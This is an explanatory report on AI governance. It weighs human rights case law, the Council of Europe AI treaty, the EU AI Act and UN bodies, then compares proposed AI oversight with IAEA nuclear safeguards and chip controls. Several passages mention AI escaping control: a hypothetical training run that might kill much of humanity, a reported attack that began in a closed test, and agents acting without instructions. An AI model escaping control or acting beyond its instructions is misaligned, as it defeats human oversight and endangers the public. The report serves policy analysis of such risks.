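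But she is right about proportionality. A judge has to decide how much loss of privacy a gain in diagnosis justifies, and the test provides no way to measure one against the other. Courts in different countries can therefore apply the same test and reach different answers. The tests still force a government to give reasons and produce evidence, as the Dutch government found in 2020.

### The SyRI judgment

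SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, was a legal instrument that Dutch authorities used to detect fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Two or more agencies agreed on a project, often covering particular neighbourhoods, and pooled their records. The law let them combine many kinds of data, including records on work, fines, taxes, property, housing, debts and benefits. A processing body replaced names with codes and ran the records through a risk model. It then restored the names of people the model flagged, and government analysts decided which of them to report. According to Leiden University's *Risk profiling act SyRI off the table* (2020), the responsible agency could follow up with desk research, a home visit or a hearing to prepare sanctions.

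A group of civil society organisations and two well-known writers, joined by a trade union federation, sued the state under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The English version of the judgment is The Hague District Court's *ECLI NL RBDHA 2020 1878* (2020).

| Test | Question | The court's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Interference | Did SyRI interfere with private life? | Yes |
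| Legal basis | Was the legislation accessible and clear enough for people to foresee its effects? | The court left this open |
| Legitimate aim | Did it pursue a permitted purpose? | Yes: fighting fraud in the interest of economic welfare |
| Necessity | Did it meet a pressing social need? | Yes |
| Proportionality | Did it strike a fair balance between that need and private life? | No |

The judges accepted that the government had a good reason to look for fraud. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* calls this finding somewhat disappointing, but it made the judgment harder to dismiss because the court still ruled against the government. Rechtspraak's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, the Dutch judiciary's summary, explains that a state applying new technology has a special responsibility to balance the benefits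 against the intrusion on private life. Outsiders could not check whether SyRI struck that balance because the government kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that people would otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection. The government also had no duty to tell people that it had analysed their data.

The court held that the SyRI legislation had no binding effect, and the government did not appeal. The court did not find that SyRI discriminated, but it thought that a system aimed at poor neighbourhoods might, and that nobody could rule this out without more information. Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory* reports that after the ruling the Dutch employment agency began to review its own fraud systems and many municipal councils questioned similar local systems.

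In effect, the state lost because it would not show how its system worked. This is a useful precedent for AI because a court does not need to understand a model to rule against a government that hides it. But the case was winnable because the system belonged to the government, people knew it existed, and it rested on a statute that judges could set aside. Even then, the remedy came about six years after the legislation took effect in 2014.

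### A training run with a small risk of catastrophe

Advanced AI raises a harder problem than SyRI. Suppose a company in a European country plans to train a model far more capable than any before it. Suppose also that some experts put the chance that the model escapes control and kills a large part of humanity at one in a thousand, while others think the danger is imaginary. What does the government owe its people before training begins? The real debate is similarly divided. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, describes some participants warning of human extinction and others replying that panic hides present harms such as discriminatory algorithms.

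Article 2 of the European Convention requires states to protect life as well as refrain from taking it, and the duty to protect extends to dangers that private companies create. The leading case on dangerous activities is *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004). A methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul buried nearby homes in 1993, killing 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier. The European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life, and that states must regulate dangerous activities, including by licensing and supervising them, and inform the people at risk.

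Scientific doubt does not remove the duty. In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), a case about decades of illegal dumping and burning of waste near Naples, the court held that Italy could not escape its duty by arguing that nobody had proved what the pollution did to a particular applicant's health. An important part of the duty was to investigate how large the risk was.

Under these cases, the government in the example would need the power to find out what the company was training, a competent assessment of the danger, and rules for containing the model. It would also have to tell the public what it had learned. If it had heard serious warnings but had no way to check them, it would be in much the same position as the authorities in Istanbul.

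It is much less clear whether the state must forbid the run. In *Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997), people who lived near an old nuclear power station wanted a court to review its licence extension. The European Court held that they had no right to such a hearing because they had not shown that the station exposed them personally to a danger that was serious, specific and, above all, imminent. The judges were divided, and the case concerned access to a court, not the right to life. Even so, a one-in-a-thousand risk that experts dispute and that everyone shares equally is neither specific nor clearly imminent.

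At the higher estimate, the expected death toll is one-thousandth of eight billion people, or eight million, so a person who reasoned from that figure would want to stop the run. The case law does not require a judge to make this calculation. The European Court asks whether the authorities knew or should have known of a real danger and responded reasonably, and it usually leaves them wide discretion over the means. Proportionality does not settle the matter either, because a ban would interfere with the company's property and might delay medical advances, and a judge would have to weigh those harms against a probability on which the experts disagree.

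Geography also limits the law. In *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), young people in Portugal tried to hold other European countries responsible for the effects of their greenhouse gas emissions. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that those countries had no jurisdiction over them. People challenging a training run in another country would probably meet the same obstacle. Most advanced AI models come from the United States and China, which are not parties to the European Convention on Human Rights. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights also requires states to protect life against foreseeable threats from private companies, but that duty would be hard to enforce in court in either country.

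### The Council of Europe's treaty on AI

European governments tried to fill some of these gaps with a treaty. The Council of Europe (2024) opened the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius in September of that year. It is the first binding international treaty on AI. All 46 members of the organisation drafted it with the European Union and non-members including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, but without China.

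Each party must adopt or maintain measures to keep the design, development and use of AI systems consistent with human rights. The treaty's principles include transparency, equality, privacy and reliability. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must receive enough information to contest a decision and be able to complain to an authority. Article 16 requires measures to identify, prevent and reduce risks, including testing before first use "where appropriate". The phrase "adopt or maintain" lets a government argue that its existing laws are enough.

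Article 16 also requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or a ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The party doesn't have to impose one, and the clause applies to the use of AI systems, not to the training of more capable ones.

The exemptions are wide. Parties need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, although such activities must still comply with international law. The treaty also excludes national defence, as well as research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless developers test them in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The July attack on Hugging Face began in a test, so the treaty might have applied to that test. But someone would have had to recognise the danger beforehand, and OpenAI had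 believed that its test environment was closed. Parties must still, as appropriate, exchange information about significant risks that arise in research.

American agencies have addressed incidents of this kind without a treaty. In October 2026, three of them published ten voluntary practices for responding when an AI agent acts without instructions during training or evaluation, according to *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a bulletin from the Turkish law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin.

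### What the treaty asks of companies

Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, compares the drafts that the convention's negotiating committee made public. The drafts from 2022 and early 2023 applied to AI systems "regardless of whether" public or private actors were responsible, and gave individuals specific rights, such as access to records and review by a human. The committee removed the direct regulation of companies and most of these rights from the draft it released in July 2023.

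In the final text, a state must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to companies that act on their behalf. For other companies it must "address risks and impacts", and it declares whether it will do so by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart, and the official explanatory report says that voluntary measures may count. A state could therefore try to meet its obligation to address the risks from an AI developer largely by encouraging the developer to behave well.

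Campaigners blamed the participation of the United States and other non-members for weaker safeguards and for shutting civil society out of the drafting. The Council of Europe says that 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry took part, along with other international organisations. Both accounts may be accurate, because the smaller drafting group met in confidence. The governments' negotiating positions remain secret, so outsiders cannot trace each concession to the state that demanded it. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), from the Berlin policy institute GPPi, describes the treaty as a product of both ambition and compromise. Stoyanova does not think that abstract wording makes the obligations weak, since judges can interpret them in the light of human rights law. That is plausible in Europe, where the European Court often consults other treaties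 when it interprets its own, but it is less reassuring about signatories outside the court's jurisdiction.

### Monitoring and ratification

The treaty has no inspectors or court. Each party must set up or designate an independent domestic body to oversee compliance, and must report to a Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can recommend how to interpret the treaty and help parties settle disputes. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* notes that the text sets no sanctions for a government that fails to comply. A party can leave with little more than three months' notice.

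None of these mechanisms is operating yet, because the treaty is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The Council of Europe's monthly treaty record, *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), shows that the European Union ratified on 15 May 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories in late October and no other ratification. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification does not count towards the three. Four more signatories would have to ratify, and if the last did so on 10 December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

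A Council of Europe leaflet claims that the signatories include every member of the G7, the group of large industrial democracies. That is true only if the EU's signature counts for France, Germany and Italy, which, like all other EU countries, have not signed individually. Unless an EU country signs, the three ratifications must come from the 15 other European signatories, among them the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

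Portfolio gives two reasons for the delay. Ratification can require a vote in parliament, legal checks and new national rules, all of which take longer than signing. Governments may also be wary of the Conference of the Parties, which could gradually build shared expectations of what the vague provisions require. The article draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the treaty "expressive hard law" because it has the form of binding law but so far serves mainly to announce a position. Signatories already have one duty, to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Otherwise they gain a reputation for supporting AI regulation while giving up little, much as Hathaway found governments could with human rights treaties.

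China cannot currently join the treaty. States that did not help draft it can join only after it enters into force, and only if every party agrees to invite them.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's ratification means more than a signature because the EU already had its own AI law. It has declared that it will apply the treaty to companies through that law, the 2024 AI Act, which binds them directly. Norway has promised to apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies, while Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures".

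The AI Act sorts AI by risk, and its duties take effect in stages. It bans some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. Systems it classes as high-risk, including software that helps authorities decide who receives welfare benefits, must meet requirements for data quality, documentation and human oversight. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. The Act presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, assess and reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

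Regulators can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a banned practice. The limit for developers of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3%. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. An American company can ignore a recommendation from the Conference of the Parties, but it would lose a market of about 450 million people if it defied a withdrawal order.

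Unlike the treaty, the Act is also made concrete through standards. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin report that the EU cited the first harmonised standard under the Act in October 2026. It describes how a provider of high-risk AI can set up a quality management system. Using the standard is voluntary, but a company that does so is presumed to meet the Act's requirement for such a system.

Control of market access works only on companies that want to sell. Foreign militaries, and developers that train a model outside the EU and keep it for internal use, are largely beyond the reach of the EU AI Act. The Act also excludes systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A dangerous model could therefore escape from a laboratory before its developer had any product to withdraw.

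### The United Nations track

The UN can bring in China, which the European instruments leave out. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and publish a yearly summary of existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The summary may inform policy but not prescribe it. At the Dialogue, governments and other interested groups discuss the findings and exchange experience. The resolution set the Dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI.

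Neither can regulate anyone. The United States nevertheless opposed the Panel's membership when the General Assembly approved it in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The Panel could matter legally because the duty to protect life depends on what a government knew or should have known. If a broad group of scientists described a specific danger from advanced training runs, a government would find it harder to claim that the danger was unforeseeable. If the experts were evenly split, it could make that claim more easily.

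Between September and November 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for independent verification and for red lines, meaning limits on AI that no government or company may cross. Human rights law provides a good basis for some red lines, such as a ban on using AI for torture or arbitrary mass surveillance. It is much less useful for verification. The UN's human rights committees depend on governments' reports and individuals' complaints, and budget cuts have weakened Türk's office. Verification would require access to data centres and unreleased models, and no human rights body has a right to either.

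In November 2026 the European Parliament voted 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution on AI and European institutions. The resolution proposed adding new rights to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including one to "algorithmic transparency". The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reports that it also called for an international agreement on technologies that affect global security, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation.

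## The nuclear non-proliferation regime and its inspectors

The European Parliament took as its model the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. Under the treaty, IAEA inspectors may enter a plant, measure what is inside and compare the result with the government's own figures, a right that no human rights body has. Governments had begun with a far more drastic plan in 1946.

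### The Baruch Plan of 1946

At the start of 1946 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and its government asked a group of advisers how to keep other countries from building them. David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity authority, chaired the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied much of its science. The advisers did not believe inspection alone could work, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material. Inspectors at a nationally owned plant would have to guess what its government intended. The group proposed that an international authority should control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself, leaving governments with research and other activities that posed little risk. Inspectors could then easily recognize a violation, because any enrichment plant outside the authority's control would be one, whatever its owner claimed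 it was for.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations that June, added demands that violators be punished without fail and that the five permanent members of the Security Council give up their veto in such cases. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only once the system of control was working.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied within days by proposing the opposite order, with the weapons banned and destroyed within three months before any discussion of control. He also refused to give up the veto. Either order required one side to take the first risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and abandoned its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check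 what Soviet scientists were doing. In December a UN commission backed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not pass the Security Council over a Soviet veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Better drafting would probably not have saved the plan, since Stalin had ordered a crash programme in 1945 and did not want to stay behind permanently. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil 2024) attributes a similar idea for AI to the British investor Ian Hogarth. A joint international laboratory on a figurative island would do all research on superintelligence, and governments would forbid such research elsewhere. This idea would face the same difficulty, because the leading country would have to hand over its lead before it could be sure that its rivals had stopped.

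### What the treaty trades

By 1964, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested nuclear weapons, and the first two wanted the spread to stop. The treaty they negotiated with other governments defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so only these five countries qualify. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them.

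All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection of all their nuclear material in peaceful use. In return they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and countries that have it are to help them with it. The five also promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline. The treaty has 191 parties, according to NDTV's *UN Nuclear Treaty Talks End Without Deal Amid US-Iran Dispute*.

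The treaty forbids the weapon but not the ability to make one. A party may enrich uranium or separate plutonium from used reactor fuel as long as it declares the activity and lets inspectors check it. This made the treaty acceptable to industrial countries such as Japan and West Germany. It also lets a party legally come within months or less of a bomb, a situation Lilienthal's group had wanted to rule out.

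Civilian nuclear assistance can also spread the means to build weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on conditions for nuclear sales. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) suggests that an AI agreement could attract members by sharing the benefits of AI. India's test is a reason to share those benefits through a service that the supplier can withdraw, rather than by handing over model weights.

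### How safeguards work

Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In a country with a full safeguards agreement, they work roughly as follows.

1. The government declares all its nuclear material and gives the agency design information for each plant. Inspectors visit to confirm that the plant matches the design, since a hidden pipe could carry material away.

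2. Operators keep accounts. They divide a plant into areas, record what enters and leaves each one, and normally measure everything on hand about once a year. The government passes these figures to the agency.

3. Inspectors fix seals to containers and install cameras where material could leave. An unbroken seal lets them rely on an earlier measurement without repeating it. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge.

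4. Inspectors return to compare the plant's records with the government's reports, count and weigh items, measure radiation and take samples for a laboratory. They come more often where a government could use the material quickly. The agency aims to detect a loss of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, and a loss of low-enriched uranium within a year.

5. More than 140 countries also accept the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that the agency introduced in 1997. They must declare related activities that may involve no nuclear material at all, such as making parts for centrifuges. Inspectors can visit more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium.

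6. The agency draws a conclusion about each country every year. If the government cannot explain a discrepancy, the director general reports it to the Board of Governors, which can find the country in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council.

Wasil and colleagues describe a 35-member Board. Countries with advanced nuclear technology hold 13 seats, and the agency's members elect the other 22 for two-year terms, so the leading nuclear powers always take part in the judgment.

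Routine inspection is extensive and mostly uneventful. *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (News, 2026) reports that inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2025, visited over 1,400 facilities and other locations, and reached conclusions for 179 countries. For many countries, the agency can vouch only for the material that the government declared. In recent years, fewer than half of the countries assessed have received the broader conclusion that they have no undeclared material either.

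The IAEA bases its inspection schedule on how long it takes to turn nuclear material into a weapon, because governments need time to respond to a warning. Someone can copy a model's weights in hours, so an AI inspectorate would have to monitor an earlier step to give useful warning. Under some proposals, it would track advanced chips much as the IAEA tracks uranium.

### What the accounts can miss

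Accountants at a nuclear plant compare what should be there with what they find:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel, might start the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receive 8,000 kg, ship out 7,950 kg and find 110 kg at the end. It should have 150 kg, so on paper 40 kg is missing. The agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The missing 40 kg would therefore be enough for about five bombs.

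But if the operators can measure the 8,000 kg only to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, ten times the significant quantity. The 40 kg that seems to be missing may be hidden at an unknown site or stuck in the plant's pipes, or it may be a measurement error.

Inspectors could reliably detect only thefts much larger than 80 kg if that figure is a standard deviation, the usual measure of how far results scatter around the true value, and the errors follow a normal distribution. To limit false alarms to 5% of years, they could raise the alarm only when the measured shortfall exceeded 1.645 × 80, or about 132 kg. A theft would have to be another 132 kg larger, or about 263 kg in all, to have a 95% chance of pushing the measured shortfall past that threshold. This is 33 significant quantities. Detecting an 8 kg theft just as reliably would require a standard deviation of about 2.4 kg, or 0.03%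 of the year's plutonium.

Balancing the accounts every month reduces the smallest loss that inspectors would reliably catch to about 22 kg, because a month's share is about 667 kg and a 1% error on that is 6.7 kg. A thief could still take 5 kg a month and have 60 kg by the end of the year. Adding the months together would help expose this if the errors were random, because random errors partly cancel out. But a badly calibrated instrument errs in the same direction every month, so its errors add up.

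In 2003 Japan announced that its small reprocessing plant at Tokai could not account for 206 kg of the roughly 6,900 kg of plutonium it had handled over 25 years. After further work, the government traced most of the missing material to waste and other causes and reduced the figure to 59 kg, still more than seven times the 8 kg threshold for a "significant quantity". No evidence emerged that anyone had taken any. Critics also consider the threshold too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg.

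Accounting at a big plant cannot show that nobody has taken enough material for a bomb. The agency therefore also relies on cameras, seals and inspectors who stay on the site, so that a thief would have to get the plutonium past them as well as hide the loss in the accounts.

### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq exposed a different weakness. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year and found the declared reactor fuel in order. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were trying to enrich uranium elsewhere at Tuwaitha and at sites the inspectors never saw. They used large electromagnets, a method from the Manhattan Project that most experts thought obsolete. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also planned to make a single bomb from the declared fuel between inspections.

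Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had correctly counted the nuclear material Iraq declared, but their job was to check declared material, and Iraq had not declared its secret programme. They discovered the programme's extent only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and the Security Council gave them much wider access. The Additional Protocol was the agency's main response to this failure.

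Iraq is also the best evidence of how well inspectors can do with that kind of access. They dismantled the programme in the 1990s, and in March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the agency, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence that Iraq had revived it. The United States invaded that month anyway. American investigators later concluded that the programme had ended in 1991.

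In North Korea the inspectors caught the problem early. The government told them in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but laboratory analysis of samples indicated that it had done so several times. The agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty, but it suspended the withdrawal one day before the exit was due to take effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium production, with inspectors monitoring the freeze, in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

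The deal collapsed in late 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and on 10 January 2003 again announced its withdrawal, claiming it had already served all but one day of its notice. The Security Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, more than a decade after governments learned of the false declaration.

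### Iran up to November 2026

Wasil and colleagues begin their account of the Iranian case in 2002, when an exiled opposition group revealed secret nuclear work. The IAEA investigated, and in 2006 its Board reported Iran to the Security Council, which told Iran to stop certain activities and imposed several rounds of sanctions when it did not. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear programme and accept closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. The agency repeatedly verified that Iran was complying. The United States nevertheless withdrew in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and Iran then began to exceed the limits.

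The 2015 agreement had capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67%, but by June 2025 Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. Weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%, and most of the work of reaching that level is done by 60%. Natural uranium contains about 993 atoms of uranium-238 for every 7 of uranium-235, the useful isotope, and enrichment to 60% leaves fewer than 5 of those 993. Iran's stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, a little over ten times the 25 kg that the International Atomic Energy Agency counts as a significant quantity.

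On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. These dates come from a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to admit inspectors after the strikes. The Reuters account, which places the breach before the strikes, is more convincing because it describes the June 2026 resolution as a separate demand that Iran declare its remaining uranium.

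The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety by the end of June 2025. A second war began on 28 February 2026 with more American and Israeli strikes. By November the inspectors had still not returned to any of the bombed sites, and in the previous quarter they had inspected only the Bushehr power station (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The strikes had destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Inspectors have never visited a fourth plant, at Isfahan. According to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*, Iran declared it just before the first attack and had agreed to a visit, which the attack prevented.

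The agency believes that more than 200 kg of the uranium enriched to 60% remains at one site, but it cannot check this. Its remote monitoring has shown no sign of repairs. In a report on 13 November, the agency said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use and proposed that inspectors return in small steps, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

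Iran's ambassador to the agency has argued that the damage makes safe access "materially impossible", while the United States, Britain, France and Germany see no technical obstacle. Damage cannot fully explain Iran's position, because it has also kept inspectors out of facilities that were not attacked. Its deputy foreign minister gave a political reason in November, ruling out visits to the damaged sites until the war ends permanently and Iran's conditions are met, according to *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026) in the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. A government that expects more air strikes also has a reason not to reveal where its surviving uranium is. Any inspectorate faces this problem if one party might use the inspectors' findings to choose targets.

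Bombing did more physical damage to Iran's nuclear programme than inspectors could, but it also left the outside world without knowledge of the stockpile, which the agency had previously estimated to a tenth of a kilogram. In a paper on nuclear risk and AI, Perry World House (2026) judges that the American and Israeli effort to destroy the facilities and force Iran to bargain away its programme has not succeeded so far.

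### Did inspection keep the number down?

When the treaty took effect, five countries had tested nuclear weapons and Israel had probably built some. India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have built them since, but South Africa gave its up, leaving nine nuclear-armed states. This is far below the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy mentioned in 1963. But Kennedy was warning of a possibility while seeking a ban on nuclear tests, so the gap is only a partial measure of what policy achieved.

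People who credit the regime can point out that of the four states that built weapons later, only North Korea belonged to the treaty while developing them, and it left before testing one. No country is known to have built a bomb from material that was under full safeguards at the time. Iraq had to work in secret with an inefficient method, and the secrecy made its programme slower and more expensive. The 2015 agreement with Iran is also good evidence for inspection, since its limits held as long as all the parties complied.

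The rival explanation is that alliances, cost and coercion kept countries from building nuclear weapons, as American pressure did in South Korea and Taiwan. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argued that the threat of American sanctions deters countries that depend on the United States. Sanctions look less effective than they are, he argued, because the countries that pursue weapons anyway are mostly those with little to lose from sanctions.

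Countries may also join the treaty because they already don't want nuclear weapons, in which case they give up little by signing. This makes the treaty's effect hard to measure, and human rights treaties have the same problem. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for it in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) and still found that countries that had ratified were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Their result is evidence that the treaty works, although no statistical correction can fully capture what a government privately wanted.

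The two explanations are more compatible than their supporters suggest. American pressure works best when someone can show that a country is cheating, and inspectors are more credible than a rival's intelligence services. But inspectors cannot make a government stop, and Wasil notes that the response depends on other governments, especially the great powers. American pressure stopped allies such as Taiwan and South Korea, which relied on the United States for their defence. Neither the United States nor China has such leverage over the other, so an AI treaty between them would have to work without it.

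### The veto

The Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto either measure. Those five are also the only nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognises. Baruch foresaw the trouble the veto would cause, and Iran's case illustrates it.

The 2015 agreement included a way around the veto, known as "snapback". If any of the powers in the agreement complained that Iran had broken it, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. No country could therefore use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, according to Business Standard's *Russia, China veto US proposal to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026).

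Russia and China replied that the move was invalid and that the sanctions had expired for good in October 2025. Snapback had formally restored the sanctions, but it could not make a great power carry them out. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that the two countries rejected all eight experts whom the UN Secretariat proposed in April 2026 to monitor the sanctions. In September they vetoed an extension of the experts' mandate, although 11 of the Security Council's 15 members voted for it. The committee that oversees the sanctions has no chair and cannot work. Russia had ended similar monitoring for North Korea with a veto in March 2024.

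No member of the Board of Governors has a veto, so the Board can still reach a verdict. On 9 September 2026 it voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Council discussed the matter in October but is unlikely to impose anything new.

### The right to leave

Article X of the treaty lets a party withdraw if the party itself decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice and explain its reasons. Its duty to accept full safeguards generally ends when it leaves, so a country can acquire enrichment plants as a member in good standing, withdraw, and use them for weapons. In 2009 the Security Council affirmed that a country remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving, and it encouraged suppliers to demand their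 equipment back. Neither step would have stopped North Korea, which had built its main reactor itself.

Iran may be the next country to leave the NPT. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported a debate on withdrawal in mid-November. The head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee has also said that parliament could pass a withdrawal law very quickly if the country's leadership decided to leave, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*. Russia, which shields Iran in the Security Council, does not want it to withdraw.

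A treaty without an exit would have attracted fewer members, and the notice period gives other governments a warning. Three months was a reasonable time to respond to a country that still had to build a bomb. But AI capabilities can change greatly within a few months, so under the same clause a departing country could gain most of the advantage it wanted before the notice ran out.

### An unequal treaty

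The treaty permanently divides its members into five that may have nuclear weapons and the rest, which may not. Inspection of the five's civilian plants is voluntary. According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90% of them American or Russian. The last treaty limiting those two arsenals expired in February 2026. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group allowed civilian nuclear trade with India, which had stayed outside the treaty and kept its weapons. Members without nuclear weapons had accepted inspection of all their nuclear material to obtain such trade.

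This resentment surfaces at the review conferences that members normally hold every five years. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed outcome, as the previous two had in 2015 and 2022. Its president said that an important obstacle was a clause stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran objected to being singled out and wanted the conference to condemn the attacks on its facilities. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) blames the deadlock on this one regional dispute and argues that review conferences should not focus on such issues.

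Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers, which resisted serious talks on disarmament. The drafts support this wider view. Negotiators had already removed a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate new limits, along with any mention of North Korea's nuclear programme, so even a successful conference would have agreed on very little. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) likewise describes several disputes among a handful of countries.

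The failure did not release anyone from the treaty, and most members still meet their obligations under it. They have waited since 1970 for the five nuclear-weapon states to disarm. If the United States and China proposed an AI treaty that let them keep the most capable systems and forbade others to build any, other governments could cite this history to support requests for firm dates and a share of the benefits at the start.

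## Could AI chips be inspected as nuclear material is?

People who want an IAEA for AI usually propose that its inspectors count chips, because a trained model is a file, which inspectors can't weigh or seal. But training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised processors running for months, in buildings that draw as much electricity as a town. These processors are expensive objects with serial numbers, and only a few companies can make them.

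### Chips compared with uranium

Natural uranium is common, but few organisations can enrich it, so inspectors can concentrate on enrichment plants and their output. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, treats training as the counterpart of enrichment and advanced chips as the scarce input governments can control. He thinks chips are easier to control at the source than nuclear equipment. Each of the sensitive goods the Nuclear Suppliers Group watches has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making an advanced AI chip each depend on a single company. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips is an advanced AI chip, so controls could exempt the chips in phones and cars.

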